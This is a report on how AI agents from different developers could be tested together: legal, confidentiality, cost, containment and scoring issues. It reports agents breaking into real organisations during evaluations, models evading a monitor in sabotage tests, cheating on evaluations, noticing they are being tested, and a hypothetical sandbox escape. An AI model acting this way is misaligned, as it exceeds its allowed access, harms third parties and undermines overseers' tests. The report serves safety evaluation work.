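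Industry leaders disagree about whether they need more protection than this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports both positions and quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want regulation and an exemption at the same time.

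In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of a panel of antitrust experts also opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted official guidance. The panel was considering agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Such agreements are much harder to defend than a joint test.

The legal risk grows when developers agree on what to do about the results. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Developers would take a similar risk if they set a shared pass mark for a joint test and promised each other not to exceed it.

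An agreement not to release any model until it passes could also be a problem, because it would coordinate release dates. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that American courts can excuse harm to competition because of a safety benefit, citing a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers. Developers can avoid much of this risk by testing together and then deciding separately what to do.

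They can also use the DOJ's business review procedure, in which companies describe a plan in advance and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". If partners in a research venture notify the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, people who sue them can recover only their actual losses, not the usual triple damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as partial.

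Neither measure would stop a private lawsuit. Leading AI developers have already been sued for allegedly coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The DOJ and FTC could make such suits less likely to succeed by addressing joint testing in their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies last issued these guidelines in 2000 and are now updating them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

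### What a joint transcript reveals

Developers probably worry more about what rivals could learn from joint tests than about competition law. Suppose two developers' agents negotiate 200 times, and the transcripts show that one agent always gives in after the third refusal. Both developers would need the transcripts to understand what went wrong, but the other agent's developer could also exploit the weakness by training its own agent to refuse three times.

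A rival could also use a large number of outputs to train a cheaper model that imitates the original, a practice known as distillation. Ehsan considers this a little-discussed obstacle to cross-testing. The risk seems smaller in a joint test than in ordinary commercial access, because a few hundred negotiations contain much less text than a large customer can buy. Information about weaknesses is probably more sensitive, since even a short transcript can reveal one.

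The simplest protection is to share scores but not transcripts. However, a developer that learns only that its agent colluded in 30% of markets may not know how to fix it. An outside institution could hold the transcripts in confidence and show each developer the parts it needs, but developers' current negotiations with outside evaluators suggest this would be hard to arrange.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes negotiations over evaluators who would work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies fear that these evaluators could take secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. This would help protect secrets, but it would also exclude the people best placed to run a joint test, which requires an understanding of both companies' models.

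Publication is another source of conflict. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, 2026, and Anthropic's position seemed to soften within days. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, while it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it doesn't seek to approve whole reports but does redact confidential information. In a report on a joint test, the same passage could contain both companies' secrets. If each company can remove whatever it considers confidential, readers may learn that two agents failed but not what either did.

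Written warnings also create legal risk. Musk argued that a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. He saw this as an advantage of cross-testing, since it would make companies listen. Ehsan points out that it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to refuse, because a company that doesn't take part won't receive a warning. A government could remove that incentive by requiring every developer to take part.

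### Incompatible tools and changing models

Even if developers are willing, their agents don't fit easily into the same test. For many of its 2025 tests, Anthropic used a text-only scaffold it had designed for Claude. Models had to write tool requests between special tags in the conversation, while OpenAI's models normally use a separate mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Most often, they claimed to be using a tool but ended their turn without calling it.

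A mistake like this could look like misconduct in a joint test. If a purchasing agent says it has paid but the payment never arrives, the supplier's agent may conclude that the purchasing agent is lying and retaliate. Such mistakes will affect more runs as the number of agents grows. If four agents each make one in 6% of runs, independently, then 22% of runs (1 − 0.94⁴) would contain at least one.

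The scaffold can also distort comparisons between models. In Anthropic's sabotage tests, Claude models were much better than OpenAI's at completing a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their scaffold, which discarded a model's private reasoning between turns and so may have held back models that rely on it. If agents from both developers were tested together, a tester might mistake this handicap for a weakness in OpenAI's models that the Claude agents had exploited.

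The standard testing software OpenAI suggested would help, but developers would have to agree on a standard that doesn't favour one model. If every agent used the same unfamiliar scaffold, the test would be fair but unrealistic. Each developer could instead supply its own scaffold, and the agents could communicate through a common protocol such as A2A, much as they would in real use. But testers then couldn't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

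Agents also differ in the size of their context window, the amount of text they can consider at once. A negotiation of 200 messages at 500 tokens each is 100,000 tokens long. An agent with room for only 64,000 would have to drop or summarise more than a third of it, and might break a promise because it no longer had a record of making it.

Long conversations are also expensive, because an agent normally rereads everything before it replies. In the same negotiation, the two agents write 100,000 tokens but read about 10 million. Doubling the length to 400 messages would raise the reading to about 40 million tokens, because reading grows with the square of the length. Three hundred runs of the shorter negotiation, enough to put a useful upper limit on the rate of a rare failure if none occurs, would take about 3 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost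 $6,000 for one pair of models and about $800,000 for all 135 cross-developer pairs among six developers with three models each. Developers' discounts for repeated text would reduce the bill. A large developer could easily afford it, but most university groups would have to test only a few pairs.

Testing mixed groups of agents may take more runs than testing single agents, because more things vary. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system and then to several agents adds many new sources of variance.

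The models may also change before the test is over. By the time Anthropic and OpenAI published their 2025 results, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, so neither set of results covered the other company's newest model. An update during a test is worse, because it leaves the tester with two incomplete tests of different pairs of models. Developers can prevent this by keeping fixed versions available throughout the test. They already offer dated versions of many models through their APIs, but not of every product, and a product's instructions may change even when its model doesn't.

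### Who is responsible if an agent gets out

Agents under test reached real outside systems several times in 2026. The largest known case was the Hugging Face attack in July. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

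Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports two more disclosures on August 4. AISI had documented 19 actions in July that models took against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, though AISI traced them all to a few connected behaviours. AISI had to work with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users those agents had dealt with.

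AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that would normally block hacking. Its researchers don't know whether or when the agents realised that their actions were real. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring that should block an agent before it reaches an outside system.

The other disclosure concerned Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. OpenAI said its models had mistakenly received internet access and broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the access was meant to make the test realistic, but that the two companies hadn't fully agreed on how such tests should run. So even with one developer and one tester, it was unclear who was supposed to prevent the break-in.

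A test with several developers would make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. Suppose a university runs the sandbox, a Claude agent finds a way out, and a GPT agent uses it to enter a hospital's network. The university controlled the sandbox's network, Anthropic and OpenAI had each turned off their own filters, and neither agent would have done the damage alone. Each of the three organizations could reasonably argue that the others should have prevented it.

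Developers would also find it hard to stop the agents. Anthropic can shut off Claude, but GPT agents that have already learned how to escape the sandbox would keep running. Only the organisation running the sandbox can disconnect every agent, and it may not be able to read the agents' reasoning, which might give the earliest warning. If developers keep their models on their own servers, the sandbox needs a connection to each server, so nobody can isolate it completely.

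Developers now risk more serious consequences. IT Pro reports that when California sued OpenAI, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A developer that could end up in court over an escape might reasonably refuse to lend its agents to a sandbox that somebody else runs.

The participants could deal with much of this in a contract before the test. The contract would need to make one organisation responsible for the network, give that organisation the power to stop every agent, and say who pays for any damage. OpenAI and Irregular are writing a paper on good practice for containing models during tests, which could be a starting point. Testers can also avoid the problem by choosing tasks that don't involve hacking or the internet, such as a simulated market where agents only need to be able to set prices.

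### What testers can already do with public models

Anyone can buy access to several developers' public models and test them together, which is a good reason to doubt that joint testing has to wait for developers to cooperate. Lee's pricing experiment used models from four developers, and AI Digest has long had agents from several developers working together in the AI Village.

Public access also allows testers to be independent. The start-up Gray Swan says it pays for its own public assessments and controls their conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes Gray Swan's tests of how often models cheat to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan scores each model separately,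 but the differences suggest which pairs would be interesting to test together. For example, a tester could see whether Astra reports, ignores or copies a Gemini agent's cheating on a shared task.

Public access is enough for many tests of collusion, negotiation and shared work, because the harm appears in the agents' ordinary behaviour and they don't have to do anything a filter would block. A developer could run these tests too, if it followed its rivals' terms on competing use. Lack of access therefore doesn't explain why developers' system cards contain no such tests. The weak incentives to pay for them probably matter more.

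Testing by an outsider through an ordinary account is much less useful for sabotage, hacking or other serious misconduct. If a Claude agent and a Gemini agent decline to attack a simulated company together, the outsider may not be able to tell whether the models refused or the developers' filters stopped them. A criminal who found a way around the filters might get a different result. The outsider also can't read the agents' full reasoning, and could lose the account partway through the test.

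Testers who rely on public access also have to wait until each model is on sale. By then, customers may already be using any dangerous combination the testers find. Like developers, these testers also have to guess how deployers set up their agents. A deployer could test its actual setup without any developer's help. Walmart, for instance, could ask a supplier to connect a test copy of the supplier's agent to a test copy of Walmart's before either agent places a real order.

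## How a cross-developer test could be designed and scored

Suppose a tester has a secure sandbox and permission to test one model from each of six developers. They can't test every combination. If a group may include copies of the same model, six models make 21 pairs and 126 groups of four. In general, *m* models make (*m* + *k* − 1)! / (*k*! × (*m* − 1)!) different groups of *k*.

Deployers also build different agents on the same model. If each model comes with three scaffolds, there are 18 kinds of agent and 5,985 groups of four. Running each group 50 times in each of 20 scenarios would take about 6 million runs. A long negotiation between two agents might cost about $20. At that price, the runs would cost about $120 million in total, and groups of four would cost more.

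Even these counts are too low if the agents in a group have different roles. When one agent buys and the other sells, Claude buying from Gemini is a different test from Gemini buying from Claude, so the 21 pairs become 36.

When one developer releases a new version of its model, 44% of the results also go out of date, because each model belongs to 56 of the 126 groups. After three of the six developers have released new versions, only 15 of the original groups still contain only current models.

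### Which combinations to test

Testers could sample pairs of agents in proportion to how often they interact in real use. If two models have 40% and 25% of a market and agents are paired at random, 20% of interactions are between those two (2 × 0.40 × 0.25). Two models with 5% each would interact in 0.5% of cases, so 1,000 runs would include that pair about five times. This sample would estimate how often customers will have trouble, which is probably what an insurer or a marketplace operator wants to know. But outsiders would have to guess the market shares, and agents aren't paired at random in real use. For example, a shop's agent may deal with the same three suppliers every week.

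Testers who worry more about rare disasters can look for the worst combination of agents instead. They might test every combination a few times, then use most of their test runs on the ones that did badly. This approach suits dangers that someone can cause on purpose, because an attacker can choose which agents to combine.

However, the worst of many noisy results usually looks worse than it is. Suppose all 126 groups have a true failure rate of 5%, and testers run each group 50 times. There is a 78% chance that at least one group will fail in 14% or more of its runs. Testers should therefore rerun the group that appears worst and estimate its failure rate from the new runs.

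Using a fixed panel of reference agents takes far fewer tests than pairing every model with every other. With a panel of five, each new model needs only five pairings, however many models are on the market. Testers can also compare results from different years, because the partners stay the same. Open-weight models are good panel members, since their developers can't withdraw copies that testers have already downloaded. But the panel will gradually stop resembling the agents that people use, and a developer can train its model to do well with those five partners.

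### Partners the developer hasn't seen

Testers can make that kind of training much less useful by keeping some partners secret. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of tests that DeepMind designed this way for agents that learn to play simple games. Researchers can train their agents in each game world for as long as they like, but the final test adds players that the agents have never met. The first version, in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 scenarios. The second has more than 250, set in over 50 worlds.

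Melting Pot varies the proportion of unfamiliar agents in a group. In "resident" scenarios, the agents under test are the majority, and testers check whether they keep cooperating with a few strangers present. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority, often to test whether a newcomer can learn the majority's conventions. If one developer's self-driving cars always pull left for an ambulance, a visitor scenario would place one of them among cars that pull right to test whether it starts pulling right too.

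*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the same idea to language-model agents. Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, which included haggling and collective action by workers. The organisers then ranked the agents in new scenarios, and the top five played each other. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms.

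Contestants in the Concordia contest submitted only a scaffold. The organisers kept the choice of language model out of the competition, so nobody could win by paying for a better one. A cross-developer test would instead vary the model and hold the scaffold as constant as possible.

Keeping partners secret would also be harder. Every developer knows that its agent will meet Claude, GPT and Gemini, and can practise against the public versions. The testers could still keep the partners' scaffolds and instructions secret, or include a model that isn't public yet if its developer agrees.

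With a limited budget, it would make sense to combine these approaches by running every new model against a small public panel, adding a few secret partners, and spending the rest on the pairings that are most common in real use or look most dangerous.

### What the agents should do

The task has to give agents a reason to affect each other. For example, two firms' agents could book delivery slots at the same loading dock. A hospital that uses neither agent could also need the dock for urgent supplies.

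This scenario tests how agents share a limited resource. Testers can add trade by letting the agents swap or sell slots, and delegation by letting one agent book for the other. They can create a conflict by having each firm tell its agent to put the firm's own deliveries first. Neither instruction is harmful, but the agents can't both follow their instructions when the dock is full.

The length of the test also matters. In a single simulated day, an agent that loses a slot unfairly has little time to respond. In a 30-day test, it may retaliate the next morning, or the two agents may agree on a rota, but only if testers let the agents keep their notes overnight.

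Agents should also join and leave during the test. On day 15, the testers could replace one firm's agent with a new agent that never agreed to the rota, and check whether the replaced agent can still change bookings. Yang and colleagues want future tests to include agents joining and leaving.

Changing all of these things at once would make the results impossible to interpret. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, present free software for changing them one at a time. It extends Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AISI. The tester writes a configuration file with separate settings for each part of the experiment:

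| Part | What the tester can set |
|---|---|
| Agents | Each agent's model, role, instructions and tools |
| Communication | Who can send messages to whom, including one-way links |
| Memory | Six switches, which control for example whether an agent sees its own past reasoning or the actions of others |
| Turns | The order in which agents act, one tool call at a time |
| Scenario | Web browsing, coding, desktop work, customer service, or sharing out limited resources |

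To test whether shared memory makes a group of Claude and GPT agents clash more, a tester would change only the memory switches. Replacing the GPT agent with a Gemini agent also means changing one setting.

Hagag and colleagues made most of their scenarios by adapting single-agent tests. Sometimes they split one job among specialist agents, and other times they put several agents with different jobs in the same environment, such as fixing different bugs in one codebase. A developer with a large collection of single-agent tests could adapt them in the same way.

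The software has agents take turns, whereas agents in real use act at the same time, so a test could miss what happens when two of them book the same slot in the same second. Hagag and colleagues also acknowledge that they could try only a small part of the enormous number of possible configurations.

### Measuring what the mixture adds

Suppose the testers run the loading dock with agents from developers A and B, and count a run as a failure if the hospital's delivery is late. Two A agents fail in 2% of runs, two B agents in 3%, and one of each in 12%. The mixed pair's failure rate is 9.5 percentage points higher than the 2.5% average for the two same-model pairs.

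The same method works for larger groups if testers weight the average by the number of agents of each model. For a group of three A agents and one B agent, testers would run one group of four A agents and another of four B agents. The comparison rate would be three quarters of the A group's rate plus one quarter of the B group's rate.

The excess needs a margin of error. With 300 runs of each pairing, the rates above correspond to 6, 9 and 36 failures, and the 95% confidence interval for the excess is about 5.6 to 13.4 points. With only 50 runs of each and roughly the same rates, the interval would be about 0 to 19 points, so testers couldn't be confident that mixing had made any difference. They can often narrow the interval by using the same simulated days for every pairing and comparing results day by day, as Hagag and colleagues do with their tasks.

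These comparisons show what happens when the models change, but not whether the failure requires a second agent. To find out, the testers would also have one agent handle both firms' bookings. If the hospital's delivery is late just as often, a single agent is enough to produce the failure.

Results from copies of one model are harder to use as a baseline when the agents have different roles. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models on games such as Werewolf, in which a hidden minority tries to deceive everyone else. As the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games against other models but only 37% against copies of itself. Its low score against copies could mean that it deceives badly, that it is good at detecting deception, or that the game favours the majority. Testers can separate these explanations by keeping the model on one side fixed and changing the model on the other.

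### Replacing one agent at a time

If A and B do badly together, testers will want to know which one to change. They can replace each in turn with a reference agent, R. Suppose that two copies of R fail in 2% of runs. The table shows three possible results.

| A with R | B with R | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | B copes badly with unfamiliar partners |
| 3% | 3% | Something about this particular pair causes the failures |
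| 11% | 11% | Both cope badly with unfamiliar partners, or R is hard to work with |

In the first row, B's developer should probably examine its agent, even though B did fine with copies of itself. In the last row, the testers need a second reference agent, because R itself may behave oddly.

In the second row, replacing either A or B alone lowers the failure rate from 12% to 3%, so each agent seems to account for 9 points. But the pair fails only 10 points more often than two copies of R, so the two shares can't both be right. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes the same problem for two steps that cause a failure only jointly. Each step looks either fully responsible or irrelevant, depending on how the test treats the other step.

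Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide the credit. Testers start with two reference agents, swap in A and B one at a time, and average each agent's effect over both possible orders. In the second row, A adds 1 point if it comes first (2% to 3%) and 9 if it comes second (3% to 12%), for an average of 5. B also gets 5. In the first row, the same calculation gives A 1 point and B 9.

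Two agents can receive equal shares of the points even when one is more at fault. A might cancel its old slot before booking a new one, as the dock's rules require, while B takes any slot that becomes free. Changing either habit would fix the problem, but most people would want B to change. If the dock has no rule about this, the only good reason to prefer one fix may be that it is easier. Developers can learn which changes would work by replacing agents, but somebody still has to decide how a well-behaved agent should act.

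### What to score

So far, the only failure has been a late delivery to the hospital. A test needs several scores, because agents can satisfy the firms they work for while harming a third party. Melting Pot's main score is how well the agents under test do, but Agapiou and colleagues suggest that testers also check whether the other players do worse once those agents join.

For tasks that involve dividing resources, testers can often calculate the harm without human or AI judgement. Hagag and colleagues use two measures. "Regret" is the share of the best possible total that the group fails to achieve. "Coalition advantage" is how much more the average member of a secret alliance gets than the average agent outside it. Suppose four agents could have produced benefits worth 100 but produce only 80, and two secretly allied agents get 24 each while the other two get 16 each. Regret is then 20%,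 and the coalition advantage is 8.

To measure how far harmful behaviour spreads, Hagag and colleagues have a language model score each agent 0 if it refused to take part, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps but didn't carry them out, and 1 if it acted. The average of these scores is the "propagation depth". If one of four agents refuses, one plans and two act, the depth is (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 4, or about 0.63. If one acts and three refuse, it is 0.25. A simple count of successful attacks would score both runs the same.

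The measure has two weaknesses. It gives two agents that only plan harm the same total as one agent that causes it, even though only the second case hurts anyone. It also doesn't show whether the behaviour passed from one agent to another or whether each agent received the same bad instruction separately.

Testers also need to record whether the group did its job. Agents that refuse to book any slots will never delay the hospital, but they would be useless. Hagag and colleagues therefore pair each harmful test with a harmless one in the same set-up and report how often agents complete the harmless tasks.

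Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment. Suppose an agent puts a false note in the shared calendar saying that the hospital has closed. Removing the agent doesn't remove the note, or any bookings that other agents made because of it. The dock testers could revoke the agent's access, wait a few simulated days, and check whether the hospital's slots have returned to normal.

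Many security studies instead report a single "attack success rate", which depends on what they count. For example, a test might have 10 runs, with four agents in each receiving five malicious messages apiece. If 12 of the 200 messages work, 9 of the 40 agents are fooled, and 6 of the 10 runs end in harm, the attack success rate could be 6%, 22.5% or 60%. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers include the unit counted in the rate's name, such as "per-message" or "per-run", and define what counts as a success.

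### How many runs

As with a single agent, testers need about 300 runs without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If one run fails, they need about 470 runs in total.

The plan for 6 million runs includes only 50 for each group in each scenario, so seeing no failures in those 50 would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Increasing this to 300 runs each would bring the total to 36 million. Testers will have to combine results from similar groups or scenarios, and accept that they may miss a rare failure that affects only one group or scenario.

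The runs also have to be independent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used games about racing to develop AI to measure how often models make unsafe choices. Its pilots with larger groups recorded 6,120 decisions from 180 races, with only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. Players in a race respond to each other, so their decisions can't count as separate tests. According to the paper, having so few races per combination makes individual results noisy. Ten races without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

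The AI judge that scores the runs can make mistakes too. Hagag and colleagues' judge agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample of 100. If 1% of runs truly fail and a judge wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, 300 runs will produce about three real failures and six false alarms. When failures are rare, people have to check every run the judge flags and a sample of those it passes.

### Tracing a failure through the logs

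Replacing whole agents shows which models do badly together, but a developer also needs to know what went wrong in a particular run. In Shah's example, a customer service agent reads a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. The mistake was the decision, and issuing the refund only carried it out. In a mixed group, one developer's agent might make that decision and another developer's agent might issue the refund.

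Reading the transcript is an unreliable way to find the cause of a failure. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best AI judges identified the decisive step only about 14% of the time. People do much better but still disagree. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues had three annotators read 536 failed runs by groups of agents and mark the first point where each could have been corrected. All three chose the same event in 74% of cases. According to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such disagreement isn't necessarily an error, because a group's failure can have several plausible explanations.

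Good logs make it possible to test these explanations. At a minimum, the testers should record:

- every message, with its sender, its recipients and the exact text
- what each agent could see when it acted
- every tool call and its result
- everything that agents wrote to memory or read from it
- who gave whom permission to do what
- the order of events

Yang and colleagues add that each run should include a record of the models, the settings, the state of the environment and the version of the scorer. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later editing. Such logs would be especially useful in a joint test because each company has a motive to make its own agent look better.

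Testers can use the logs to draw a dependency graph, with a point for each event and an arrow wherever one event used information or permission from another. For example, B might write in the shared calendar that the hospital has cancelled its delivery, and A might read the note and take the hospital's slot. The graph would then have an arrow from B's note to A's reading of it, and another from that reading to A's booking. Testers can start from the late delivery, follow the arrows backwards, and ignore any event the arrows don't lead to.

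But an arrow shows only that A had read the note before it made the booking. A might have taken the slot anyway.

### Replaying a run with one thing changed

To find out whether the note contributed to the failure, the testers have to return to the moment before A read it and let the agents continue from there many times, both with the note and without it. If 40 of 50 continuations fail with the note and 10 of 50 fail without it, they have good evidence that it contributed. One continuation of each kind would prove very little, because agents don't always act the same way in the same situation.

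Luan and colleagues restarted failed tasks from the beginning, using groups of agents that all ran on one DeepSeek model with its randomness setting at zero. The same failure recurred only 68% of the time. A tester who removed a message and reran the task once could therefore easily see the failure disappear by chance.

Their own tool, SymTrace, records every exchange with a model or a tool. To replay a run, it restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded answers, after checking that each request matches the original. When the replay reaches the point the tester wants to investigate, the recorded answers stop and the agents continue live. This raised the proportion of runs with the same failure to 81%. The rest differed because models still vary after the replay ends. The tester has to reset any outside systems separately. If a loading dock still has last week's bookings, for example,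 the replay is no use.

Restoring a saved state may also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. When they restored each state several times with the same random seed, the copies always agreed with each other. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and adding it fixed the problem.

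The differences never changed the final result in this experiment. The experiment also used a fixed program rather than a language model, so it doesn't show how much such errors matter for real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier event should first measure how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run.

An exact match will usually be impossible with models that developers run on their own servers. Shah explains that their output can vary even at the lowest randomness setting, partly because it depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Testers would instead have to show that unchanged replays produce the same failure about as often as the live system does.

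They also have to choose what replaces the element they remove. If they delete B's note, A has less to read, which might change its behaviour for unrelated reasons. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe several alternatives, such as correcting the error or substituting harmless text of the same length.

Another of their alternatives is to keep the words and change who appears to have written them. They cite an experiment in which models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often if it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory rather than from their own earlier thinking. This would be particularly useful in a cross-developer test, where testers could show A the same note under the name of another A agent to find out whether A trusts copies of itself more than other agents.

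Changing one thing at a time can miss a joint cause. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which two agents sent numbers to a third, which combined them. Sometimes both numbers were wrong and correcting only one didn't help, while in other cases correcting either was enough. A method that replaced one message at a time found none of the joint causes in these tests. The paper's method also tries pairs of messages, but only pairs from different agents that the dependency graph marks as possible joint causes. It found every correct set of repairs in 24 small arithmetic tasks, with about half as many model calls as trying everything.

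This worked because the graph was complete and the researchers had a correct version of every bad message. When they hid 10% of the graph's arrows in a larger set of simulated cases, the method's score for finding the full set of repairs fell from 100% to 55%. In a joint test, a developer that withholds its model's reasoning, or messages between its agent's helpers, would create similar gaps. Other participants might then blame an agent they can see for a failure that began in the withheld material.

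### Whether the result will hold outside the test

Agents may behave differently if they realise they are in a test, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in AISI's simulated exercises. This problem is worse in a group, because one agent that realises can tell the others. Testers should look for such messages, but discarding those runs isn't enough, since other agents may have noticed without saying so. A better check is to run the same scenario with more and less realistic details. If failures are much more common in the more realistic versions, the results from the less realistic ones were probably too optimistic.

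The partners may also be unrealistic. If the testers tell every agent to be fair and helpful, they will learn little about a market where deployers tell their agents never to accept a first offer. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match real use. A marketplace operator could help by checking whether the pairings that fail most often in the test also have the most disputes on its platform. The test is useful if it ranks the pairings by failure rate in roughly the right order, even if the rates themselves are wrong.

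The results apply only to the model versions tested. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety evaluation of individual agents, found that newer versions were safer in some model families, but by inconsistent amounts. Testers therefore can't estimate a new version's safety by adjusting an old result by a fixed amount. In a mixed group, updating one model can also change how its partners behave, even if the partners haven't been updated.

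Testers don't need to repeat every run right away after an update. If A and B used to fail in 12% of runs, 24 clean runs with B's new version are enough to say with 95% confidence that the rate is now lower. To say with the same confidence that it is below 1%, they would again need about 300 clean runs.

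## Who would run cross-developer tests, and what would follow from the results

After an update, someone has to notice that the old result no longer applies and arrange a new test. At the loading dock, where a pair of agents from different developers made the hospital's delivery late in 12% of runs, the organisation running the test would need both current models and a sandbox it could shut down immediately. It would also have to keep each developer's secrets from the other, find funding and decide how much to publish. Someone would then have to fix the problem, even if both agents had followed their instructions and broken none of the dock's rules.

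Paying for computing is probably the easiest part of running these tests. If six developers each offer three models, every new model has 15 possible partners from other companies. At the illustrative cost of $6,000 for 300 long negotiations between two models, testing a new model with all 15 partners would cost $90,000. If each developer released four new models a year, the annual computing bill would be about $2.2 million, or $43 million with 20 scenarios instead of one. Staff would cost extra, but a government or a large developer could afford a programme of this size.

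Secrecy and authority are harder, and no candidate is good at everything.

| Who would run the tests | Main advantage | Main weakness | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, by agreement | They hold the models and can read their reasoning | Each would be judging a rival | Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models separately in 2025 |
| Government institutes | They have no product to protect | Developers may refuse them access | The UK's AISI has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models separately |
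| Independent evaluators | Some now work inside developers | They are small and depend on developers' consent | METR has investigated OpenAI's agents and is now looking at Anthropic's |
| Marketplaces and other platforms | They can refuse entry and change the rules | They can't see inside the models | Microsoft attacked agents on its own internal platform, all on OpenAI models |

Developers could start testing soonest because they don't need anyone else's permission to use their own models. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could hold the transcripts for them. But it couldn't force a developer to take part, and it might struggle to publish a result that one of its members disliked if the members controlled its budget.

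### Tests as a condition of entry

A marketplace has more power over the firms that want to trade on it. Reid and colleagues propose that where organisations deploy agents under shared rules, those rules should require every organisation to take part in joint tests. The marketplace would provide a sandbox that resembles real trading and share the results with all participants. For example, a new seller's agent might have to trade for a simulated month with test copies of the existing sellers' agents before it could list anything.

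This arrangement avoids one problem developers face, because the sellers bring their own agents with the scaffold and instructions they really use.

A seller could pass a marketplace's test and then change the model its agent uses. The marketplace could require a new test after every change, but a seller may not know when the model's developer has replaced the version behind a product. Strict tests might also drive sellers to a marketplace that has none. And a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when sellers' agents collude, so it shouldn't be the only one to see the results.

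Technical differences could also hinder joint testing. Reid and colleagues warn that if Microsoft, Amazon and Google adopt different standards for agents, firms that build on their frameworks may not be able to use shared infrastructure. Where there is no shared sandbox, or a firm can't know in advance whom its agent will meet, they suggest testing against a range of imitation counterparties, including copies of the firm's own agent, though they consider this less valid than a joint test.

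### The international joint testing exercises

Government institutes have worked out how to run joint tests, but not how to test the way agents interact. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began with a pilot on one foundation model, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

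The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants split the work in two.

| | Leaks and fraud | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Singapore | UK |
| Models acting as agents | One large closed model, one smaller open-weight model | Two open-source models |
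| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks |
| Scoring | People, with two AI judges for comparison | Whether the agent solved the puzzle |
| What the testers varied | Language and type of risk | Randomness, computing budget, instructions and tools |

The exercise brought together testers from several countries, but each agent worked alone in both halves. In the fraud tests, the agents used simulated tools, and the other models only judged their transcripts.

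The study by Seah and colleagues also wouldn't help a firm decide which agents to trust, because it identifies the models only as A to F. They say their main purpose was to improve methods, and several of their lessons would carry over to a cross-developer test.

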